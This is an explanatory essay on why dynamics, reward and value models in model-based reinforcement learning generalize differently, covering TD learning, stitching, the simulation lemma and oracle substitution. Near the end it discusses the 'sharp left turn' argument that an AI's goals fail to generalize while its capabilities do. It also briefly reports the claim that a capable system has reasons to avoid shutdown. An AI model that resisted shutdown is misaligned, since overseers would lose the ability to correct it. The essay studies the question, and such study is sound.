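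Theory gives another reason why equal data may not produce equal learning. Che's *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, focuses on models that are linear in a set of known features. In ordinary supervised learning, such as training a reward model, a reasonable amount of data is enough if the model can represent the true function and the data vary in every direction of the feature space.

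Those two conditions are not enough for offline reinforcement learning. Che cites a proof that some problems still need an impractically large dataset, even if the model can represent the value function of every policy. Theorists often add another condition, Bellman completeness, which requires that the model can also represent the bootstrapped targets built from any estimate it could produce. Adding functions to the model can break this condition, because it adds new targets to represent. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a value function will do worse on any particular problem. They do show that training a value model on the same data as a dynamics or reward model doesn't guarantee that the two are equally hard to learn.

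*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way generalization can inflate values. Suppose an action earns a reward and leads to a state that looks much like the current one. Raising the action's estimated value in the current state also raises it in the next state, so the maximum there tends to select the same action. This raises the target, which raises both estimates further. If this continued, the estimate would approach r / (1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and the grid's discount of 0.95, that is 20, even if the agent could collect the reward only once.

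Their evidence is that in training batches from the Atari game Alien, the best next action was often the same as the recorded one. This fits the explanation, but the match could have another cause, because good play often repeats an action, for example when the player moves along a corridor.

Many offline methods counter overestimation by lowering the value estimates of actions that are missing from the data. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies how this pessimism affects performance in new situations. Its experiments use a simulated arm whose shoulder sits at one of four points on a circle during training and at any point on the circle during testing, so the training and test tasks differ only by a rotation.

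In one study, networks learned to copy fixed value targets that were too low (pessimistic) by different amounts. When the pattern of pessimism was the same in all four positions, test performance stayed near optimal, even with values too low by ten times the largest possible return. When the pattern differed between positions, performance was never better than in the first case and fell as the pessimism increased. In a real offline dataset, the pattern depends on which actions the data cover in each position. Uneven coverage can therefore distort the value targets as well as leave gaps between them.

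### A target that depends on everything else

The value of a cell depends on the agent's policy, while the next cell and the reward for a move do not. If training turns the wandering policy into one that takes shortest routes, the correct undiscounted value of the example cell rises from 0.2 to 1, and the network has to unlearn an answer that was right before, even though the recorded transitions have not changed. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, found that networks trained by reinforcement learning gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, a problem she calls capacity loss.

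Errors in the dynamics and reward models also carry over to the value function if it trains on trajectories that the dynamics model generates, as in Dreamer 4. If the reward model predicts 0.01 instead of 0 on every ordinary step, the errors for a policy that never reaches the marker add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2, when the correct value is 0. A dynamics model that is wrong on 1% of steps makes at least one mistake in about 14% of 15-step trajectories.

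This dependence complicates any test of the value function. Moving the marker and adding a wall both change the correct values of many cells. If the value function's error rises in either test, the increase combines a failure to generalize with the effect of a change in the rewards or the dynamics.

### Gradient interference and learning dynamics

Bootstrapped targets can also affect how much a network generalizes. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, studied this through gradient interference. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how the parameters should change to reduce that loss. The interference between two examples is the inner product of their gradients:

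interference(u, v) = ∇J(u) · ∇J(v)

If the loss gradients of two examples have a positive inner product, a training step on one also reduces the error on the other. If the inner product is near zero, the network learns the two separately, much as a table would.

In one experiment, researchers trained agents and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures, from SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10, and tested both on new pictures. The agents saw a small window of each picture and could move the window or name what the picture showed. Among the classifiers, networks with less interference had smaller generalization gaps (correlation above 0.9). Among the agents trained with TD learning, the relationship was weakly reversed, so low interference tended to go with memorization.

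Experiments on ordinary regression gave similar results to TD learning, so part of the contrast may be between predicting classes and predicting numbers. Except in experiments where agents learned a policy directly, training set size explained almost all of the variation in the gap.

In a second, cleaner comparison, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on recorded expert play from three Atari games and measured how an update on one moment changed the error up to 30 time steps before or after it. With fixed targets, the update also reduced error up to about ten time steps away. With Q-learning, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and shrank faster with distance.

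One of the fixed targets was bootstrapped, adding a reward to a discounted estimate for the next state, but the estimate came from a network that had already finished training. This target worked about as well as the fixed targets that copied the finished network's values directly. The difficulty thus seems to come from estimates that change while the network learns, rather than from adding an estimate to a reward. The experiment didn't test the networks on new situations, so it links this difficulty to a larger generalization gap only indirectly.

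Bengio and colleagues show how such estimates can discourage generalization, using an example of six consecutive states with no rewards and no discounting. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each target is 1 higher than the estimate it corrects, so an update that spreads to neighboring states improves their estimates too. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in direction, so an update that spreads makes the estimates for half of the states worse. They also tried targets that blend n-step returns of different lengths. Putting more weight on long returns made the gradients of neighboring states more similar.

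*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) explains why TD learning corrects jagged errors more strongly than smooth ones. Suppose the grid's estimates are 0.1 too high in every cell. Away from the walls and the goal, each target is then 0.095 too high, so the training error is only 0.005. Now suppose the errors alternate like the colors of a chessboard, with estimates 0.1 too high on white cells and 0.1 too low on black ones. Every move changes the color, so the target for a white cell is 0.095 too low and the training error is 0.195, 39 times as large.

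In the general result, each component of the value error shrinks over training time t in proportion to

exp(−t × (1 − γλ))

where λ describes how the component changes from one state to the next. It is 1 for a constant error and −1 for an alternating one. TD learning thus corrects jagged errors first and smooth ones last, while Monte Carlo training corrects them at the same rate. Most networks find smooth functions easiest to generalize, but TD learning delivers the smooth part of the value function late. By then, the network may already have learned to treat states separately.

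Lyle and colleagues trained a network on one state at a time and recorded how its estimates for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, these updates changed the other estimates less in networks previously trained with TD learning than in networks with random parameters. In networks trained without rewards, the updates still changed the estimates for other states.

If early targets harm generalization, a new network trained only on the final values, a method called distillation, should generalize better. On four Atari games, networks distilled from a finished agent changed actions less often when the researchers altered the image slightly. On the Procgen games, Lyle and colleagues trained new networks to copy the finished agents' policies. The copies did at least as well as the originals on new levels, and clearly better in five games.

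The new networks learned from the finished agents' outputs, so better information can't explain a better result on new levels. The stable targets or the fresh start are more likely explanations. However, the test on new levels distilled only policies. A direct test for value functions would compare distilled ones with the originals on new levels, using exact values as the reference where the environment is small enough to compute them.

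### Values that leak through walls

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) studies value functions that take a goal as an extra input and estimate how quickly an agent can reach it. In a simulated maze, a standard network trained with TD learning generalized too much, giving high values to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall.

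Suppose a wall in the grid separates columns 5 and 6, with a gap only in the bottom row. From (6, 10), the marker at (10, 10) is four moves away, so the value is 0.86. From the neighboring cell (5, 10), the agent has to go down to the gap and back up, which takes 23 moves, so the value is 0.32. The reward model can predict zero for every move in both cells. The dynamics model only has to learn that moving right from (5, 10) fails. The value function has to represent a sharp drop between two cells with nearly identical coordinates, and the size of that drop depends on where the gap is.

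To find the cause, Kang and colleagues swapped the network designs of two methods. The standard TD method used an ordinary network, and the other method, which didn't leak, used a design that builds in some properties of travel distance. The TD method leaked less with the second design, while the other method's estimates failed altogether with an ordinary network. They concluded that the design mattered more than the training objective. But that design lowered performance on robot manipulation tasks, so they proposed another, which measures the distance between learned representations of the state and the goal. The full method built on it did best on 20 of 22 datasets.

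This contradicts the broad claim that TD learning always makes value functions memorize, but it is compatible with what Bengio, Lyle and their colleagues measured. Their strongest evidence came from networks that process game images, where an update at one moment barely helped at the next. The maze networks took a few numbers describing position as input, so two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall had almost the same input. A network can generalize too little between consecutive moments of a game and too much between nearby points in a maze. In both cases, how similarly the network treats two states doesn't match how many steps separate them. A single measure of how much a value function generalizes would miss the difference between these two errors.

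### Joining parts of different trajectories

Bootstrapping can also help generalization. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from (1, 1) to (5, 5) and stops, and another takes a shortest route from (5, 5) to the marker. The Monte Carlo return from (1, 1) is zero because the first trajectory never reaches the marker. Bootstrapping propagates the value of 0.63 at (5, 5) back along the first trajectory and gives (1, 1) its correct value of 0.42, even though neither trajectory covers the whole route. Researchers call this stitching.

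*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) treats stitching as a generalization problem, in which the agent must handle a familiar start and a familiar goal that never appear together in one trajectory. It studies methods that turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning by taking a later state from a recorded trajectory as the goal and training a policy to imitate the action that led there. Such a policy is never trained on (1, 1) paired with the marker, even with unlimited data from the same behavior policies.

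Earlier supervised methods had done well on a popular set of mazes designed to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in those mazes already appeared together in the training data. They built new datasets without this overlap, and two supervised methods struggled on them. For one of the two, ten times as much data barely helped and a deeper network made no difference.

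Adding artificial training examples improved one of the methods on five of the six maze tasks. If a trajectory's goal lies near a state on another trajectory, the added example replaces that goal with one that the second trajectory reached later. In the grid, this would pair (1, 1) with the marker. The main experiments compare supervised methods with and without these examples, so they show what the supervised methods lack but not how much better TD learning would do. The case for TD learning depends on the argument about how values travel backward.

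*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) makes a more direct comparison in a grid world where an agent moves boxes to target positions. In one test, the agent trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, it trained with some boxes already in place and then had to move them all.

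Value functions trained on Monte Carlo returns could stitch too. TD learning did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference. Both methods became unreliable in the diagonal test as the number of boxes grew, partly because moving several boxes in two stages can create arrangements that never occurred in training.

These results don't contradict Ghugare and colleagues, whose supervised methods learned to imitate actions from a fixed dataset. The agents in the box experiments estimated values and collected their own data as they learned. A Monte Carlo value function can stitch trajectories if its network gives similar values to similar states, because what it learned from one trajectory then carries over to another. Bootstrapping therefore isn't the only way to stitch, and network size is another factor to hold constant when comparing a value function with other components.

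## Putting dynamics, reward and value errors on one scale

Calculating a component gap requires both components' errors to be in the same unit, but the units usually differ. A dynamics model that predicts images has an error in squared pixel brightness, a reward model in squared reward, and a value function in squared return.

These units depend on arbitrary choices. If reaching the marker in the toy grid gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the best policy would stay the same, but a reward model with the same relative errors would have 100 times the squared error. Doubling every number in an encoder's output quadruples the squared error of a dynamics model that predicts it. Either change would alter a component gap calculated from raw errors without making any component better or worse.

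Dividing test error by training error removes the units, but the ratio depends on how low the training error was. Suppose the dynamics model goes from 0.1% wrong to 2% wrong when the marker moves, and the reward model goes from 5% to 25%. The dynamics model's error grows 20 times and the reward model's only 5 times, although the reward model gains about ten times as many errors. If longer training cut the dynamics model's training error to 0.01% and left its test error at 2%, the ratio would rise to 200 even though the model handled new situations as well as before. A reward model that predicts zero everywhere, as DreamerV3's nearly did in some of Lee and colleagues' tests, can have a ratio of 1.

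Another option is to compare each model with a simple guess, as Hansen and Wang did when they compared predicted video with repeating the last frame. The result depends on how good the guess is. In the grid, guessing that a step brings no reward is right 99.6% of the time, while guessing that the agent doesn't move is wrong on most steps. A reward model can therefore learn a lot and still barely beat the simple guess.

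### From prediction errors to value errors

A more useful common unit is the return, since that is what the agent tries to maximize. The simulation lemma converts reward and transition errors into this unit by comparing a policy's value in the real environment with its value in the learned model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof for rewards between 0 and 1, and the same steps work for rewards between 0 and any R_max.

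Let e_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action. Let e_P be the largest L1 error in the next-state distribution, which is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities, ignoring signs, over all next states. Write P·V for the average value of the next state. The two values are then

V = r + γP·V

V̂ = r̂ + γP̂·V̂

Their difference has three parts:

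V − V̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)·V + γP̂·(V − V̂)

The first part is at most e_R. The third is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest one.

For the second part, every value lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), the return from earning R_max at every step. Subtracting the midpoint of that range from every value doesn't change this part, because the probabilities in P and P̂ both sum to 1. After the subtraction, no value is further than R_max/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, so the second part is at most γ × e_P × R_max/(2(1 − γ)). Together, the three limits give

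D ≤ e_R + γe_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γe_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the reward error contributes at most 0.01/0.01 = 1. The dynamics error contributes at most 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5. The highest possible value is 100.

The dynamics term is larger because a wrong reward affects one step, while a wrong transition can put the agent in a state where it earns nothing from then on. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the dynamics term grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. The reward term grows only linearly with the horizon.

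That doesn't make dynamics errors the bigger problem in practice, because e_R and e_P can differ. The reward term equals the dynamics term when e_R is 49.5 times e_P at this discount, or 9.5 times e_P at the grid's discount of 0.95. When the marker moves, the corner reward model has an e_R of 1, while a dynamics model that has learned how moves work still has an e_P of 0.

### How far the worst case is from the usual one

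Lobel and Parr describe the worst case exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The learned model predicts a reward of 0.99 in that state and a 0.5% chance at each step of moving to a second state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. This 0.5% corresponds to an L1 error of 0.01, because L1 error counts both the probability lost from the first state and the equal probability added to the second. The true value is 100 and the model's value is 66.2, so the error is 33.8.

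They prove that reward and transition errors of this size can't do more damage than that. The standard bound of 50.5 in total is therefore too high by about half. It counts another 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has already misplaced much of it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact limit is

D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

An error reaches even this limit only if it occurs in the state where the agent spends all its time and always lowers the value. Most errors are less harmful. If the dynamics model puts the agent in (5, 6) instead of (6, 5) while the goal marker is at (10, 10), the estimated value doesn't change, since both cells are nine moves from the goal.

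The bound also uses the largest error over all states and actions, which makes it useless for many real models. If a model of the grid assigns probability 1 to the wrong next state for a single move, e_P is 2, the maximum L1 error. The dynamics term is then 380, although no value in the grid exceeds 1. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the model's error and another for how far the policy departs from the behavior policy. The second term links the value error to coverage, because a policy that acts differently from the behavior policy visits states and actions that the data represent poorly.

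A value error also doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Lobel and Parr show that an agent following the best policy under its model loses at most twice the value error. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward model that predicts 0.01 too much at every step raises every value by 1 but doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

The relative importance of the two errors also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For a task of H steps without discounting and with rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give the standard bound as

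e_R × H + e_P × H(H − 1) / 4

With 15 steps and both errors at 0.01, the reward error contributes at most 0.15 and the dynamics error at most 0.525, which is 3.5 times as much instead of 49.5 times. An agent that ends its plans with a learned value function, as TD-MPC2 does, also adds that function's error. No fixed conversion between dynamics, reward and value errors therefore suits every agent.

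### Better predictions without better control

Training usually minimizes a dynamics model's average error on recorded data, but a lower average error doesn't guarantee a higher return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with PETS, an agent that learns a dynamics model and plans by simulating many action sequences. Training teaches the model to assign high likelihood to the next states in the data, but the agent uses it to choose actions that earn reward. Lambert and colleagues call this difference objective mismatch.

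On Cart Pole, PETS reached its maximum reward of 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving. Lambert and colleagues also trained sets of 50 models on data spread evenly over the states and actions, and tested the planner after each pass through the data. The reward peaked at a very different time from the held-out likelihood, which was still improving slowly after 500 passes.

In a third test, they started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. They looked for this failure deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often it happens by itself. But across 1,000 Cart Pole models, higher likelihood on expert data went with higher reward, and the relationship broke down on data that covered more of the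 state space.

The most relevant result for comparing components comes from tests that moved the goal. The standard task is to keep the cart at the center of the track, and the recorded positions clustered there as training went on. Lambert and colleagues then kept the same dynamics models but gave the planner reward functions with other target positions. The agent did well on targets near the center and worse on targets further away.

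The failures came from a dynamics model with little data about the places where the new goal sent the agent. A wrong idea of the goal can't explain them, because the researchers supplied each reward function. In the toy grid, the dynamics model handles a moved marker easily, partly because the behavior policy visits a wide range of states. We can't assume the same in other experiments that move the goal, because the new goal may also change which states the agent visits.

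*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a recent model that predicts latent states. Its planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, those with better one-step predictions planned better over short distances, but the least accurate version planned best over long distances. Three versions are too few to establish a pattern, but the paper argues that the model already contains what long plans need and that the planner's objective fails to use it. If so, the failures at long range would be a poor measure of the dynamics model's error.

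### One error for states and rewards

In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring generalization gaps for dynamics and reward on the same data, using robot simulations. They trained a model called TrajWorld on more than a million trajectories from 80 simulated environments. TrajWorld breaks each state, action and reward into single numbers and predicts the next state and reward from the previous steps.

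Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, three environments it had not seen. Each environment has five datasets, collected by policies that range from random to expert. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the 15 datasets and tested it on all five datasets from the same environment. Of the resulting 75 pairs of training and test data, 15 use the same kind of data for both and 60 use different kinds. Pretraining on the 80 environments lowered the average error for 12 of the 15 training datasets.

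Yin and colleagues combine state and reward errors into one mean absolute error for each pair, so their results can't show which prediction generalized worse. The reward may also have little influence on that average. If the state consists of 17 numbers and every number counts equally, the reward error gets one eighteenth of the weight.

Their overall comparison also divides each error by that of a TrajWorld model without pretraining. This ratio shows which model predicts better, but not how much a model's error rises from familiar to unfamiliar data.

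Yin and colleagues also used the models to estimate the returns of various policies by simulating each policy for 2,000 steps and adding up the discounted predicted rewards. This puts the error in units of return, but it still combines mistakes about states with mistakes about rewards. TrajWorld was slightly worse than some other methods at picking the best policy. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because TrajWorld can't predict values outside the range in its training data, so if it is trained on data from poor policies, it may underestimate the rewards of good ones. The limit applies to states too, but it probably affects rewards more, because better policies earn higher rewards almost by definition.

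### Replacing one component with the truth

Oracle substitution compares components without converting their prediction errors to a common unit. The researcher replaces one learned component with the true one, such as the dynamics model with the simulator, and measures how much the return improves. The improvement is the return lost to that component's errors, so it is in the same unit for every component.

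However, the answer depends on which other components are still learned. In the earlier case, the marker has moved to (1, 10), and the agent has a bad dynamics model and a reward model that still points to (10, 10). The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the marker. The figures in the first row are invented.

| | Learned reward model | True reward function |
|---|---|---|
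| Learned dynamics model | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| True dynamics | 0 | 1 |

How important each component looks depends on the order in which the researcher replaces them. Replacing the reward model raises the success rate by 0.2 if it is replaced first, and by 1 if it is replaced after the dynamics model. Replacing the dynamics model lowers the rate by 0.1 if it is replaced first, but raises it by 0.7 if it is replaced after the reward model.

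One option is to average over the two orders, which credits the reward model with 0.6 and the dynamics model with 0.3. These add up to the whole improvement of 0.9. Each average is a Shapley value, a term from game theory. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a shared effect, but it hides that neither replacement helps much alone. With three components, it requires testing all eight combinations of learned and true parts.

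Replacing the value function is harder, because the true value depends on the policy and calculating it may amount to solving the task. True values also contain correct information about later rewards, so they can make up for much of the reward model's error. Suppose the agent plans one step ahead with true values but the wrong reward model. It walks straight to the cell beside the marker and stops there, because its reward model predicts no reward for entering the goal, entering would end the episode, and the true value of staying nearby is high. The return is still zero, although the true values corrected every move except the last. He et al. removed MuZero's value network for a similar reason when they compared its learned model with a perfect one.

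The same dependence appears when researchers add and remove parts of an agent. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) tests a robot controller with one-step and multi-step value targets. On a difficult balancing task, switching to multi-step targets raised the average return from 186 to 387 and the success rate from 0% to 19%, although results varied widely between runs. On a hurdle task, multi-step targets improved a basic version of the controller, but removing them from the full version did not lower average performance.

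### What agents gain from true dynamics

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, replaced the learned dynamics model with the simulator in agents that use value expansion. These agents run the dynamics model forward for several steps, add up the rewards, and use the value function only to estimate the rewards after that. Critic expansion uses this to compute better targets for the value function, and actor expansion uses it to improve the policy. The experiments covered up to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with nine runs per setting.

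With critic expansion, the true dynamics raised final performance by at most about 20%, and looking more than five steps ahead brought no clear benefit. With actor expansion, the true dynamics did not improve final performance, and agents with the learned model learned slightly faster. Long simulations often made actor expansion unstable with either the learned or the true dynamics. On four small Atari-style games, critic expansion did not help even with the true dynamics.

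Palenicek and colleagues ruled out noisier value targets and the choice of discount as explanations. They also found that the average target was about the same however far ahead the agent looked, which suggests that the value function was already accurate and left little for a perfect dynamics model to correct. The agents learned and acted in the same environment, where the learned model's errors were small, so the results don't show how much true dynamics would help in an unfamiliar one.

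The effect of replacing the model with a perfect simulator also depends on how the agent uses the model. The researchers left out agents that train on simulated transitions as if they were real, because a perfect simulator would give those agents unlimited real data. The effect would probably be much larger for them.

Giving an agent the true dynamics can make it worse. Some offline methods train a policy inside a learned dynamics model and penalize it where the model seems unreliable. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, so there were no errors to penalize. All of these methods then failed completely on most of the test environments.

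The paper attributes this result to errors in the value function. Simulated attempts are short and start from recorded states, so the agent reaches some states only on the last step. Training uses the value function's estimates for these states but never corrects them, so any overestimate spreads back to earlier states. The penalty on the learned model may have limited this by accident. A researcher who used the replacement to measure how much dynamics errors reduce performance would get a negative number because of errors in the value targets.

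The reverse test replaces a trained component with an untrained one. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) did this with the dynamics model of a robot planner that follows a series of goal images, keeping the encoder, goals and search the same. On a drawer-opening task, the planner succeeded in all 30 attempts with the trained model and none with the untrained one. On a door-closing task with the same encoder, it succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with the trained model and 27 with the untrained one. In a separate test of door closing under snow, with a newer encoder, success fell from 28 of 30 to none.

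The planner could apparently close the door in clear conditions without predicting the effects of its actions. A dynamics model could therefore fail badly in a new situation without lowering the success rate on that task, and a test based on the return would show no generalization gap.

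## Whether unequal data is a confound or part of the explanation

In the hypothetical grid example, the reward model's generalization gap was 48 points and the dynamics model's was 2, a component gap of 46 points. Whether the unequal data are a confound depends on the question. They are a confound if we want to know whether the reward model would still generalize worse with both models trained on equally good data. But if we want to know how a finished agent will behave when trained the way people actually train agents, the unequal data are part of the reason it fails.

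Statisticians call the two answers the total effect and the direct effect. The total effect is the difference in generalization gap under ordinary training, including any part caused by the reward model's poorer data. The direct effect is the difference that remains when both models train on equally good data. Data quality is a mediator, a variable through which part of the total effect passes. For example, people who drive to work may be less fit than people who cycle mainly because they get less exercise. If the difference disappeared among people who exercise equally, driving would have no direct effect on fitness, but it would still have a total effect.

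There is more than one way to hold the data equal, because it can be equally rich or equally poor. Rich data might mean many informative targets and a marker that moves during training. In the table below, the gaps of 2 and 48 come from the grid example, and the other two are invented.

| Generalization gap, in points | Poor data | Rich data |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 10 | 2 |
| Reward model | 48 | 8 |

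The total effect is 48 − 2 = 46 points. With rich data for both models, the direct effect is 8 − 2 = 6, so the difference in data accounts for the other 40 points. With poor data for both, the direct effect is 48 − 10 = 38, and the difference in data accounts for only 8. Both calculations are correct. The rich-data calculation is more useful to a developer deciding whether to collect more reward data, since nobody plans to train a dynamics model on poor data.

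Part of the inequality arises because a reward is one number per step, and part comes from developers' choices, such as the loss weights. The total effect therefore depends on how the models are trained. For instance, Levy and colleagues used a simulator that supplied a reward at every step, and their frozen reward model was good enough for planning on real robots.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the goal

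In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) makes the best-known argument that the inequality matters in itself. He expects that some AI system will eventually become skilled in fields far outside its training, and that its alignment (its pursuit of what the developers intended) will fail at the same point. He calls this the "sharp left turn."

His explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well." Many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies facts about sharing out apples. Systems that start in different places therefore end up with similar skills. But what the system is trying to achieve is a free parameter, and nothing equally strong pulls it toward the developers' goal.

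Soares writes about whole systems, so his argument has to be adapted to compare individual models. The dynamics model is only one part of a system's capabilities, which also include planning. He also argues that a capable system has reasons to avoid shutdown, which would work against any trained habit of accepting it. That argument does not apply to a comparison of prediction errors, because a reward model by itself has no incentives.

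The point that many tasks teach the same lessons applies well here. If a developer adds a million transitions from other games that use the same four moves, the dynamics model can learn from all of them. The reward model learns nothing from them about this game's goal, because the other games reward other things.

The inequality can also continue after training. If an agent expects to reach (4, 7) and finds itself in (3, 8), it immediately gets a new training target for its dynamics model. If it walks to the wrong corner, it gets no correction unless someone supplies a reward. An agent that can plan also has a reason to fix its dynamics errors, because they keep it from reaching its goal, but it has no such reason to replace the goal. On this view, an experiment that equalizes the data removes the mechanism that makes goals generalize badly.

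One could reply that developers do provide feedback about goals, by collecting human preferences and curating examples of good behavior. AI assistance may make both cheaper. How narrow the feedback is would then depend on the budget.

However, more feedback doesn't help if it repeats the same mistake. Suppose a person labels the grid episodes from a blurry camera, and an agent in (9, 10) appears to be in (10, 10). The labels will reward both cells. Ten times as many labels from the same camera would reinforce the error, and the reward model would still predict its labels perfectly. Sensor errors can affect a dynamics model too, but its mistakes about movement will often show up later, when the agent isn't where the model predicted.

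How much a goal gets corrected therefore depends on how much supervision continues. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, reviews the debate and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously the AI operates, though he ends up mostly pessimistic. In the grid, a person who checks every episode could correct the reward model soon after the marker moves. Without those checks, the agent would keep walking to the old corner.

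Soares supports his argument mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

The human analogy includes the data inequality. A lifetime provides very little information for natural selection to act on about an individual's goals (roughly the number of surviving descendants), while the individual's senses provide evidence about the world all day. The human case can therefore illustrate a total effect that includes the effect of unequal data, but it can't isolate the direct effect.

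Some commenters on the post dispute whether the human case shows a failure. One points out that humans have spread their genes far more successfully than other apes, and that many elites consciously planned to extend their bloodlines. Another argues that people's values should be compared with the brain's reward system, which shaped those values during their lives. The size of the gap depends on the reference used, just as the grid's reward model would show a different gap if it were judged against the camera's labels instead of the marker.

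### What might remain with equal data

The case for a direct effect rests mostly on simplicity. The rules of an environment may be short and apply everywhere, while a full account of what people want may be long. According to one comment on Soares's post, a model-based agent should therefore learn the true model of the world more easily than the intended reward function. The true model has a short description, and observations expose false models without anyone's help. The reward function is complex, and people's examples of it may contain systematic errors.

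A standard argument from learning theory shows why the length of a description matters. Suppose a learner considers every rule it can write in k bits, of which there are at most 2ᵏ, and picks one that fits all n training examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting all of them by luck, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such bad rule survives is therefore at most 2ᵏ × e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

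n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, about 7,200 examples are enough to learn a rule of 100 bits, and about 690,000 are enough for a rule of 10,000 bits, though fewer may also be enough. If the dynamics had the short rule and the reward the long one, the reward model could make more errors even with equal data. The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases, so under new conditions the error limit has to be multiplied by the coverage ratio.

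When several rules fit all the training data, a preference for simple rules can help or hurt, depending on whether the true rule is the simplest. In the grid, this preference favors the true account of movement but could lead to the wrong reward rule. "Reach the top right corner" depends only on the agent's position, while "reach the marker" requires comparing two positions, so a network may find the corner rule easier to learn.

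The grid can't test whether a complex objective is harder to learn, because both of its true rules are short. Testing that requires several reward functions of different lengths in one environment with fixed movement rules.

The dynamics side may not be so simple. The comment that makes the simplicity argument also qualifies it. An agent inside the world needs the laws of physics and also rules that connect the physical state to its own observations, and these rules add to the description. A false model may also be wrong in only a few places but cause great harm there, as a mistake about a single one-way door could in the grid.

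In *AnyGoal*, trained dynamics models failed on new combinations of familiar states and actions, which suggests that such models can also miss a compact rule when one exists.

The length of the reward description also depends on what the agent already knows. A description of "enter the marked cell" written from scratch has to include what a marker is and how to recognize one. If the latent state already records the marker's position, the reward model only has to compare that position with the agent's. Similarly, an objective that would take volumes to write out might be short for a model that has already learned the relevant concepts from human text. In that case, the reward could be the easier thing to learn.

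### The case that rewards are easier

Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. One argument for it starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers collect human judgments of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model is often a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large pretrained model. If such a small addition can learn what people approve of, judging outcomes would seem much easier than bringing them about.

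The size of the added layer is a poor measure of what the reward model needs, though. A linear layer that reads 4,096 numbers from the large model has 4,097 adjustable parameters, while the large model may have seven billion. But the layer can only combine features that the large model already computes, and the large model learned those features from an enormous amount of text, with a target for every word or part of a word. Most of the reward model's supervision came from that text. The layer's small size shows that the reward is easy to compute from a good representation, but the reward could still be hard to learn without one.

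A small reward model can also choose the wrong feature. Suppose the latent state in the grid contains one number that is 1 when the agent enters the marked cell and another that is 1 when it enters the top right corner. A linear reward model computes

r̂ = w₁ × (entered marked cell) + w₂ × (entered top right corner)

In the training data the two numbers are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero and training minimizes the squared error, they receive identical updates and end at 0.5 each. When the marker moves to (1, 10), the model predicts a reward of 0.5 at both the marker and the old corner. An agent planning with this model heads for whichever is closer, so it succeeds from the left half of the grid and fails from the right half. The model generalizes badly even though it has only two weights and its representation contains exactly the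 right feature.

If developers normally build reward models on large pretrained models, the benefit of that pretraining is part of the total effect. A fair comparison for the direct effect would put a dynamics model as small as the reward model on the same frozen representation, or train both models from scratch.

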